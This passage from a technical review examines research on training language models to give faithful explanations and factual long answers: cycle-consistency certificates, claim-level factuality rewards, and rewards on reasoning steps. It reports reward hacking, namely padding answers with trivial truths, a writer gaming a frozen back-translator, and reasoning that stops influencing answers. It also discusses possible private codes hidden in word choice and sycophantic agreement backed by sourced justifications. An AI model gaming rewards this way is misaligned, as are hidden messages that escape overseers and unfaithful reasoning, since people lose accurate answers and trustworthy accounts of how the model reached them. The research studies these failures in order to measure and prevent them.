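Selection by completeness also cannot fully explain the largest gains. On certificates for reachable states, the best single setting had a mean completeness of 1.00 but was sound only 27% of the time, because the rebuilt certificates contained extra, wrong facts. The router raised soundness to 83%. When several settings score 1.00 on completeness, the router must use another criterion to choose between them, and Rodriguez and colleagues do not say what it is. If that criterion was soundness, the router was choosing directly by the headline score.

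Some settings may not change the explanation. The listed options are two training checkpoints, six beam widths (how many partial texts the software keeps while searching for a probable one), and an optional restriction to valid certificate tokens. These give 24 combinations, not 37. The restriction makes little sense for English text, so it presumably applies to the second network. If so, part of the improvement came from changing how that network rebuilt the certificate from the same words.

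The prompted pairs had no such selection. Rodriguez and colleagues justify this by the time it would take, since running 37 settings of their model takes about 185 milliseconds and 37 calls to a language model would take about six minutes. But a few attempts might be enough. If errors were independent within each category, two attempts by the best pair would produce at least one sound explanation about 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower because repeated attempts by one model tend to share errors. Even so, this comparison does not show that training beats prompting.

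The verifier also required the language models to match the capitalization of state names exactly, which matters little to a reader. It counted "CounterPartyExposure" as an invented state because the certificate had "CounterpartyExposure". The trained networks can't make this mistake, with or without copying, because each state name is a single token in their vocabulary.

The trained system compares less well with the templates that produced its training data. A program that fills in a template always states the certificate's contents correctly. When the second network read these reference explanations, 96.4% were sound, a higher rate than the trained system achieved even with the router. Rodriguez and colleagues object that each new kind of certificate needs new hand-written templates. But their own system also needed the templates for training, and it would need retraining for a new set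 of states.

The held-out test is meant to show that the first network learned more than the templates. For each category, Rodriguez and colleagues held out each of the four templates in turn, trained on the other three, and tested on certificates "rendered with" the held-out one. Soundness fell by 7.6 points. However, the first network takes a certificate as input, and a certificate has no template, so it is unclear how the held-out template entered the test. The drop may therefore only reflect training on less varied text.

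Two reported figures are inconsistent with other details in the paper. A score of 76.1% is impossible on a test of 420 certificates, but that score and the percentages for individual categories are all possible on a test of 360. The paper also gives the model's size as under a million parameters, but the stated layer sizes imply about seven million for each of the two networks. The networks are still tiny compared with the prompted models, and neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

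### Private codes and charitable readers

Two networks trained together may develop a private code, in which the text carries information that a person could not get from it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) describes the classic case, in which one network converts a picture to another style and a second converts it back. The first learned to hide details of the original in a nearly invisible pattern in the converted picture, and the second used that pattern to restore them.

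Rodriguez and colleagues argue that discrete words leave no continuous channel for such a signal, and that imitation keeps the text close to the references. But word choice can also carry information, since eight free choices between two equivalent wordings give 256 combinations, enough to identify any of the 207 states. Prompted models seem to share conventions even without joint training. Pairs that used the same model for writing and reading averaged 73.7% sound, compared with 69.7% for mixed pairs.

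To test for a private code, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the explanations before the second network read them, using the single setting that scored 61.7%. Soundness fell to 6.2% when they shuffled the words, 17.1% when they swapped two state names, and zero when they replaced the content with random tokens. These results show that the second network depends on the words and their order. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that this rules out a private code, but a private code made of words would also depend on them. A better test would reword each explanation without changing its meaning, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does with descriptions of activations. If soundness then collapsed, the second network must have relied on something other than the meaning.

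For larger models, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest freezing the reader. As with the frozen bird classifier, the writer could still exploit the reader's quirks. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) used GRPO and a frozen back-translator to run the cycle in the other direction, from English mathematics to Lean and back. Average similarity between the original and returned English rose from 0.513 to 0.669. In some cases, though, the supposed Lean code closely resembled English, and the back-translator repeated the original statement, which earned a perfect reward.

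The second network can also correct a mistake in an explanation without any code. If CollateralCheck usually follows SanctionsScreening in these workflows, the network might write CollateralCheck even when the explanation says CreditCheck, and the false explanation would count as sound. Rodriguez and colleagues measured only the opposite error, in which a sound explanation fails the check. Since 96.4% of the reference explanations passed, they put the rate of these false alarms at 3.6% and call the 90.0% a lower bound on the true share of faithful explanations.

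That conclusion does not follow unless we know how often incorrect explanations pass. If the 3.6% also holds for generated text, the 90.0% is an overestimate whenever the second network passes more than about a third of the incorrect ones. The test with swapped names does not measure that rate, because 109 of the 259 explanations that were sound before the test belonged to kinds of certificate that the verifier compares mainly as unordered sets, where many swaps are harmless. Rodriguez and colleagues also have not reported a formal study in which people check the explanations against the certificates.

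Even an exact comparison at the end of the cycle can miss translation errors. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) translated Texas statutes into logic, back into English and into logic again, then used a solver to check whether the two formal versions were equivalent. The paper treats agreement as "necessary but not sufficient", because both translations into logic can share an omission. A separate language model classified the returned English as contradicting the original or unrelated to it in about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. That model makes mistakes on legal text, so neither rate is exact, but the difference suggests that passing the round trip is evidence of preserved meaning, though well short of proof.

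## Long answers rewarded claim by claim against sources

A program can compare a proof certificate with a rebuilt copy item by item because the certificate is a short list of facts. An ordinary long answer is written as prose, so the training program has to extract the factual claims before checking them.

Checking individual claims matters because rewarding only the final answer can make the rest of the text worse, as it did in chess. In medicine, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that training on the final answer alone raised the correctness score by 0.60 but lowered the factual support score by 0.43. Adding a reward for agreement with the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and hardly affected correctness. The paper calls this property faithfulness, although it means agreement with the evidence, not whether the text describes what produced the answer.

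### From prose to claims

The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that can each be true or false.
2. A search engine or a local index finds passages relevant to each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into one score.

Early metrics such as FActScore tried to check every statement. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that most long answers also contain material nobody could verify, so their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state in enough detail to check it against a reliable external source.

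Suppose a model writes: "Selection sort repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place. Its running time grows with the square of the list's length. It needs almost no extra memory. On long lists it is faster than merge sort." The last claim is false. If F of the T claims have support, precision is F/T, here 0.75. VeriScore combines this with a recall of min(F/K, 1), where K is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of question. The combination is F1, the same balance of precision and recall that captioning researchers use. With K = 4, edits to the paragraph change the scores as follows:

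| Version of the paragraph | Supported claims | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False claim dropped | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| False claim hedged, but still extracted | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False claim hedged, and no longer extracted | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Six trivial truths added | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Only one true claim kept | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

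F1 marks down the single safe sentence, but it ranks the padded paragraph, which still contains the error, above the corrected one.

Hedged sentences ("it may be faster than merge sort") are awkward to score because the result depends on whether the extractor treats them as claims. *LoGU* (2024) scores hedged claims separately and counts a hedge as justified if the model gets the same fact wrong when asked about it directly. This discourages the model from hedging facts it can answer correctly.

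Padding also raises scores on real metrics. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model, reached 82.2% this way. To counter this, they discard claims that follow from other claims in the answer, or from facts true of anyone, such as "is a person". With this filter, ordinary Mistral biographies scored 49.6%, the padded ones 36.2% and GPT-2's 0.7%.

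### Precision, detail and relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026; first released August 2025) turned VeriScore into a reward for reinforcement learning. They point out that a model can raise its precision by saying less, as with image captions. Rewarding the number of correct facts can lead a model to pad its answer with facts that don't address the question. When they asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

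Their reward therefore has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · 1[answer preferred to the reference]

The first term is precision with a 1 added to the denominator, the second rewards detail, and the third adds μ if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. A single true claim earns 0.50, compared with 0.98 for fifty true claims. Adding a claim that is true with probability q raises the expected first term whenever q exceeds F/(T + 1). For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, that threshold is about 73%. With λ = 0.1, the detail term lowers it to about 65%, so the model gains from including claims less likely to be true.

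VeriScore was too slow for online training, which must score every sampled answer before updating the weights. The original software took about two minutes per answer because it ran mostly in sequence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by sending all sentences to the extractor at once, then running the searches in parallel and judging the claims in parallel too. The checking alone used 32 high-end GPUs.

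They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on its own most factual answers and then with a variant of GRPO. These are averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the win rate against the starting model:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
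| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows have the best precision and the worst win rates, because those models drifted towards true statements with little bearing on the question. Adding the relevance term corrected this and lowered precision by less than two points. The detail term mattered less than the paper's description of a three-part reward suggests, since the main model was trained with λ set to 0. Rewarding precision alone also increased the number of supported claims, perhaps because of the 1 added to the denominator.

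Preference training (DPO) on VeriScore rankings reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the answers, though they used different models for training and evaluation.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, do not split the answer at all. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives a language model the whole answer and the retrieved passages in a single pass:

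R = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 0 otherwise.

The original selection-sort paragraph earns 0 if a passage shows that merge sort is faster. Padding no longer helps, but the model earns 1 if it drops the false claim, keeps just one true claim or writes "I don't know". Under this reward, adding a claim can never raise the expected score, however likely it is to be true. Only the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, preserves detail. In one test, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001 but stayed informative at 0.003.

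The reward also produces silent groups, which give GRPO no learning signal. If each claim is independently 90% likely to pass, an answer with 30 claims passes 4% of the time, and 71% of groups of eight such answers contain no passing answer.

Training still reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% when the reward was VeriScore. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. When the reward came from a language model that judged general quality without retrieval, the share of false claims in long answers rose slightly, to 65.4%.

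Binary RAR also preserved general quality better than the VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with Binary RAR and to 42.2 with VeriScore. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the difference to VeriScore's partial credit, which they consider easier to exploit. However, their description of the VeriScore baseline mentions no relevance term, and rewarding precision without relevance also lowered the win rate in the Llama experiments. The comparison therefore does not show that all-or-nothing scoring beats the full reward, which includes relevance.

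### A checklist prepared in advance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, moved the retrieval out of the training loop. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims and used the rest as a checklist for that question. They also trained a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true.

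During training, a language model marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With counts C, X and M, the main rewards are

R_recall = C/(C + X + M)

R_precision = C/(C + X)

R_truth = the average truth score of all claims in the answer

The total reward is κR_recall + γR_precision + μR_truth, plus small terms for general quality, length and format. The weights κ, γ and μ add up to 1, and their preferred values are ¼, ¼ and ½, respectively.

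Suppose the checklist contains the three true claims about selection sort and the fact that merge sort is faster on long lists. If the truth model is always right, the original paragraph scores 0.75 on the main terms. Dropping the false claim raises this to 0.94, adding six trivial truths raises it only to 0.83, and keeping only one true claim gives 0.81. Unlike F1, this reward ranks the corrected paragraph first.

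With Qwen2.5-14B, FActScore rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, recall rose from 0.614 to 0.776 and precision from 0.685 to 0.704. With only the truth model term, FActScore reached 69.6%, but recall on another benchmark, LongWiki, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. With only the checklist term, LongWiki recall rose to 0.678, but FActScore reached only 48.8%.

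In a separate comparison that started from a fine-tuned model, a simpler reward, FActScore plus a reward for the number of claims, came fairly close to the checklist method. Its F1 was 0.685 on LongFact, against 0.692 for the checklist method, though the gap on LongWiki was wider (0.610 against 0.651). The checklist method has a clearer advantage in speed, since it took 2.0 seconds to score an answer after a one-off preparation of 20 hours, compared with 10.9 seconds for a parallel version of VeriScore.

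Because the checklist is drawn from eight of the model's own answers, training cannot reward a fact that appears in none of them. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express facts it has already learned, not to learn new ones.

### Sourced claims and actual reasons

The method assesses "knowledge-level consistency" by inferring what the model knows from sampled text and Wikipedia, without reading the model's activations. All three rewards test whether the final answer agrees with sources. They make the answer more likely to be correct, but they don't test how the model arrived at it.

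Suppose a user asks, "Surely selection sort is a bad choice for a million items?" and the model agrees, citing the quadratic running time. Textbooks support that explanation, even if the model would have agreed with whatever the user suggested. If the model instead admitted, "I agreed because your question implied it", it would earn nothing for its honesty. VeriScore would probably skip the admission as unverifiable, an older pipeline might count it as unsupported, and Binary RAR would find no passage that contradicts it. These rewards can therefore train a model to give well-sourced justifications without making them any more faithful. Rewards for the reasoning trace, which come next, at least test whether the written steps support the answer.

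### The 2026 comparisons

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared both kinds of reinforcement learning with a supervised method, calibration-aware generation. In this method, the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable steps.

To create the training data, they scored each reasoning step with VeriScore and labelled it reliable if the share of supported claims exceeded a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that depended on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing new. They then trained the model on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers with teacher forcing. For smaller models, they added a distillation stage, which trained the model on its own samples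 to match a larger model's token probabilities.

The averages over five benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: precision / recall / F1 | Qwen3-8B: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 / 67.7 / 61.5 | 60.2 / 79.4 / 65.6 |
| VeriScore reward with detail and relevance | 63.0 / 80.6 / 68.0 | 60.3 / 78.0 / 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.6 / 81.0 / 68.1 | 62.7 / 76.2 / 65.8 |
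| Calibration-aware generation | 70.4 / 79.0 / 71.8 | 70.8 / 73.1 / 69.1 |
| The same, with distillation | – | 69.7 / 76.8 / 70.6 |

Calibration-aware generation clearly won this comparison, but the results for the two rewards are hard to reconcile with the original papers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised Llama's precision by 23 points, whereas here a reward of the same form raised it by 0.1. The untrained Llama's precision on Factory, a set of difficult questions, also differed, at 22.2% in the earlier paper and 58.9% in this one. Luo, Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 to run VeriScore and gave the Llama models some initial training in reasoning, so the baselines may not be comparable. The ranking could change with another evaluator or better-tuned rewards.

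Their analysis does clarify the choice between precision and detail. If a true claim gains u₁ and a false one loses u₂, the model should include a claim only when its probability of being true is at least u₂/(u₁ + u₂). This threshold is 0.5 if the gain and loss are equal and 0.75 if the loss is three times the gain. In their tests, thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best F1. They also flipped some labels after the model had finished reasoning. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter, so the labels influence what the model writes.

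Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, published in August, define detail separately for each question. Two language models list the points a good answer should cover, and a third merges the lists into a rubric of required and optional points. With r of the r_t required points and o of the o_t optional ones covered, the coverage score is

C_rub = 0.8 r/r_t if any required point is missing, and 0.8 + 0.2 o/o_t once all are covered.

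If there are no optional points, full coverage scores 0.8. The combined reward is 0.5G + 0.4C_rub + 0.1R_rel, where G is 1 only if every sentence is supported and R_rel is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the base model's.

The trade-off is clearest on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over two judges:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
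|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| Support only (G) | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 |
| Support, number of claims and relevance | 71% | 0.55 | 8.9 |
| Rubric only | 25% | 0.85 | 28.4 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 58% | 0.75 | 15.4 |

Rewarding support alone halved the number of claims. The reward in the third row, modelled on that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, nearly restored the number of claims but not the coverage, because it does not specify which claims the answer needs. Only the combined reward in the last row improved both support and coverage over the starting model.

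The paper reports that rewarding support alone lowered average coverage across four benchmarks from 0.459 to 0.334. Much of that drop comes from one benchmark without source documents, where coverage fell sharply under every reward, including the one for coverage. The result on FACTS Grounding is better evidence because it does not depend on that anomaly.

### Errors in splitting, retrieval and judging

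A mistake at any step of the pipeline becomes a mistake in the reward. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared several claim extractors with human annotations. One extracted claims from 97% of the sentences that contained no factual claim. The most accurate, Claimify, still missed about 12% of the checkable pieces of information, and the reward would not penalize a false statement among them.

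Extractors can also produce claims that are not in the answer. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), the original sentences supported only 86% of the claims that one method extracted from them. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on how the software split them into claims.

When retrieval finds no evidence for a claim, VeriScore counts it as unsupported, so a model loses reward for true but obscure facts. Binary RAR accepts such a claim, which lets obscure falsehoods pass. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages per question in advance, using a reference answer as the search query. Those pages are less likely to expose a false claim on a side topic that the reference answer doesn't mention.

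Judging errors matter more under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects each true claim with an independent probability of 1%. A fully correct answer with 30 claims then loses about 0.01 in precision on average, but it fails an all-or-nothing test 26% of the time. The model being trained can also learn to exploit a judge's consistent mistakes, as it can with any verifier.

Different grading models may disagree on whether training helped. Wang, Yang and colleagues had Gemini and GPT-OSS grade the same biographies, which Qwen3-4B had written from supplied sources. After training that rewarded only support from the sources, rubric coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.68 when graded by Gemini but rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when graded by GPT-OSS.

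## Reasoning steps rewarded for supporting the answer

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, but fact-checking the final answer or rewarding the model for getting it right, as is usual, does not test that reasoning. These methods can miss bad reasoning because a model does not always need good reasoning to find the right answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained models by rewarding correct answers and found that, on nearly half of their tasks, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training.

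### Whether the reasoning is used, and whether it is enough

Yu and colleagues measure two properties. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is about whether the model uses what it writes. A program cuts the reasoning off after its first k tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records p_k, the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning. With all T tokens in place, this probability is p_T. Then

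CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, computed here by treating each probability as a yes-or-no distribution. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases.

If the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything, and this never changes, CIR is 0. If p_k instead stays at 0.2 until the end of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.28 with natural logarithms. If the jump comes halfway through, CIR is 0.14, although the answer depended on the reasoning just as much. CIR is therefore lower for a model that works out the answer early and spends the remaining tokens checking it.

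Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) is about whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. A program deletes exact copies of the answer from the reasoning t, leaving t′. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, then follows t′ to an answer twice, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

where ŷ is the answer this reader gives. If the reasoning is complete, seeing the question should change nothing. The formula does not involve the right answer, so complete reasoning towards a wrong answer also scores 1.

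### What training on answers did to the reasoning

The 40 tasks come from ReasoningGym, a set of puzzles whose answers a program can check, such as rotating a grid of numbers, solving a small sudoku or finding a point in a triangle. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with GRPO. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. In the most extreme case, after training on a number puzzle, Llama 3.2 3B wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

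The models may not have needed the reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This fits how the training works, since the reward can improve the reasoning only if better reasoning leads to more right answers.

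Results were better on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. All of these models are small and date from 2024. Today's stronger models could solve more of the puzzles without written reasoning, but people also give them much harder problems, so it is unclear which result better applies to them.

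A small amount of imitation before reinforcement learning raised both CIR and SR substantially. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then rewarded correct answers as before. With 64 solutions, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without imitation. Even two to eight solutions raised SR to 0.45–0.5. On these tasks, then, rewarding answers could maintain and improve good reasoning, but did not produce it when the model's reasoning was poor to begin with.

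### Rewarding use and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues also added the measures to the reward, in separate runs:

R = R_answer + α SR, or R = R_answer + β CIR

To save computation, they cut the reasoning at ten points instead of after every token. With α or β set to 1, the rewarded measure rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, which is better evidence than a rise in the rewarded measure. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also scored the results with paraphrases of the question removed, and SR still improved. The rewards did not reliably help on tasks the model almost never solved. High costs kept them from repeating the runs with the SR reward.

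CIR is computed from the probabilities of the model being trained, so the exact gradient includes an extra term, E[∇R], which training omits if it treats CIR as a constant.

This kind of training may also reward the wrong kind of dependence. Cutting the reasoning short removes its content, but it also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses between acting and abstaining, and found that rewarding it for depending on its reasoning brought no measurable improvement over rewarding accuracy alone. The paper suggests that a model can come to depend on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content. That explanation is tentative, because the rewarded dependence did not increase either. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the accuracy reward than between the two rewards, so noise could have hidden a real effect.

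### Reasoning checked against retrieved passages

Reasoning can be both used and sufficient but start from false premises. With a search agent, a verifier can compare the premises with the passages the agent has found. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness* (first released October 2025), built such a check into a training method called VERITAS. Their agent writes down its thinking, sends a search query, receives passages and thinks again, until it gives an answer. They define three measures, one for each link in this process:

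| Measure | What it tests | Judge during training | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think–Search | The thinking gives a reason for the next query | None | 0 |
| Information–Think | The thinking uses the passages just retrieved and does not contradict them | A language model | 0.05 |
| Think–Answer | The last piece of thinking supports the answer | A program that looks for the answer's exact wording in the thinking | 0.02 |

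An answer that exactly matches the reference receives a reward of 1, and the other rewards are small by comparison. Larger weights reduced performance. Think–Search received no reward because agents trained only on answers already did well on it.

Because large language models were too slow and expensive to judge every sample, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples for Information–Think and used most of them to train a smaller judge with 14 billion parameters. Its labels matched one author's on 91 of 100 examples.

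They compared their agents with Search-R1, an existing agent trained only on answers, and with a version of it that also earned a reward for using the right format. These are averages over seven question-answering datasets:

| Training | Right answers | Information–Think | Think–Search | Think–Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| Answers and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 76.4% | 15.0% |
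| Answers and Information–Think | 44.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Answers and Think–Answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| Answers and both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 85.6% | 87.0% |

With the format reward, accuracy rose slightly while the reasoning nearly stopped supporting the answers. In one example, the agent wrote only that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen", though nothing in its reasoning led to that answer.

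Rewarding Information–Think worked best. It raised Think–Answer as much as rewarding Think–Answer directly did, so the separate Think–Answer reward added almost nothing. The test for Think–Answer is also crude. Thinking that ends with "it was either Rome or Paris" would pass as support for either answer, while a valid inference fails if it is worded differently from the answer.

The gain in Information–Think may partly reflect the agent learning what the judge accepts, because the same judge supplied the reward and produced these scores. The accuracy gain does not have this problem. It is small, but three more runs with the Information–Think reward gave accuracies between 44.2% and 44.6%, all above Search-R1.

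Xu and colleagues introduced the extra rewards only after the first pass through the training data. When they applied the Information–Think reward from the start, the score for that reward rose further, to 76.6%, and accuracy was 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's, so the agent may have traded some improvement in its answers for better-supported reasoning.

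### A right answer from the wrong triangle

A long piece of reasoning can go wrong in the middle and still end well. Yu and colleagues print an example from their model trained on MATH, to illustrate the clearer reasoning that training produced. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. In brief, the model wrote:

1. The lines y = x and y = 3 − x meet at (1.5, 1.5).
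2. The region is a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5).
3. Its area is ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5.

The answer is right, but the region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), not a triangle. The two shapes happen to have the same area. SR would very probably be 1 here, because any reader can get 4.5 from the triangle's base of 6 and height of 1.5.

Now suppose the model writes a second solution that correctly finds the square and its two diagonals of length 3, but then multiplies them without halving the result and answers 9. If these two solutions form a group, GRPO gives every token in the triangle solution an advantage of +1 and every token in the square solution an advantage of −1. The update makes the wrong triangle more likely and the right square less likely.

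Such misplaced credit tends to cancel out over many problems, but not when a bad step is a reliable shortcut to right answers, because the reward then favours it every time.

### Weighting each step by its support

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's advantage but changes how much of it each reasoning step receives. Its training questions require several linked facts, such as the year the writer of a certain song died. The model receives documents with each question. A language model also prepares a list of the facts needed to answer, for the verifier to use. In this example, the facts are that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991.

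Llama-3.3-70B, the verifier, compares each sentence of the reasoning with this list. It returns 1 if the sentence adds information that the list supports and 0 otherwise. Plans and restatements get 0, and so should true statements that the list doesn't support. The training program then multiplies the update for each sentence's tokens by a weight M:

| | Supported sentence | Unsupported sentence |
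|---|---|---|
| Solution with a positive advantage | 1 | α |
| Solution with a zero or negative advantage | α | 1 |

Setting α to 0 worked best. The two solutions to the area problem would then receive the following credit:

| Step | One score per answer | One weight per step |
|---|---|---|
| Finds where the lines meet, then answers 4.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Describes a triangle | +1 | 0 |
| Calculates the triangle's area as 4.5 | +1 | 0 or +1 |
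| Finds where the lines meet, then answers 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Describes the square | −1 | 0 |
| Calculates the square's area as 9 | −1 | −1 |

Whether the step that computes the triangle's area earns credit depends on the verifier. The arithmetic is right but the shape is wrong, so a verifier that compares the step with a correct solution might reject it, while one that checks only the arithmetic would accept it.

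With these weights, the model gets credit for finding where the lines meet and no longer learns to prefer the triangle. It does not learn to prefer the square either, because both descriptions get zero. Teaching it to prefer the square would require a separate reward for the step itself, like the one Kim and colleagues gave for each claim about a chess position.

### Fewer wrong answers, but more refusals

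FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. Some of its questions have no answer in the documents, and the model should decline those. If the untrained model is right at a rate x₀ and wrong at a rate y₀, the reward is

+y₀ for a right answer or a justified refusal, 0 for an unjustified refusal, and −x₀ for a wrong answer.

Attempting an answerable question is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds x₀/(x₀ + y₀), where x₀ and y₀ are the untrained model's rates of right and wrong answers. On the main dataset, MuSiQue, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was right 59.2% of the time and wrong 16.3%, which gives a threshold of 78%. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong twice as often and its threshold is only 62%, so for the less reliable model, guessing is worthwhile at a lower chance of being right.

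Gui and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on Qwen2.5-7B. These are averages over three datasets, counting a justified refusal as right:

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO, rewarding right answers | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with step weights | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Both changes (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

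Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the new answer reward. Adding the step weights to it raised the share of right answers by 2.6 points and cut the share of wrong ones by another 1.5. The step weights alone lowered the share of right answers by 5 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method raised the share of right answers from 80.7% with ordinary GRPO to 84.3%, and cut the share of wrong ones from 16.1% to 9.8%.

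The averages don't reflect FaithRL's lower accuracy on the MuSiQue questions that have an answer. Qwen trained with FaithRL answered 54.2% of these correctly and declined 37%, compared with 65.9% and 11% when trained with ordinary GRPO.

The share of supported sentences rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. Part of this rise may come from dropping plans and restatements, which the verifier rejects whether or not they are sound. This is consistent with a later test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the FaithRL model wrote somewhat fewer supported sentences than the GRPO model (3,584 against 3,867) and far fewer unsupported ones (1,254 against 1,861). The FaithRL model also solved more problems (86.9% against 72.3%), so the improvement was not only in style.

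Gui and colleagues call supported steps faithful, but a model may not have used a step that is correct and relevant. Steps can also be judged supported too generously. In one of their examples, the question is which song on a greatest hits album by the rapper Coolio samples Stevie Wonder. The FaithRL model concludes that "Gangsta's Paradise" is on the album because, it says, a passage mentions the song among those from his earlier albums. The passage mentions only an earlier album with that title and does not list the song. The answer is right, and Gui and colleagues describe every step as valid. The GRPO model wrote that the documents did not settle the question, declined to answer, and received no credit.

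### Support without a list of facts

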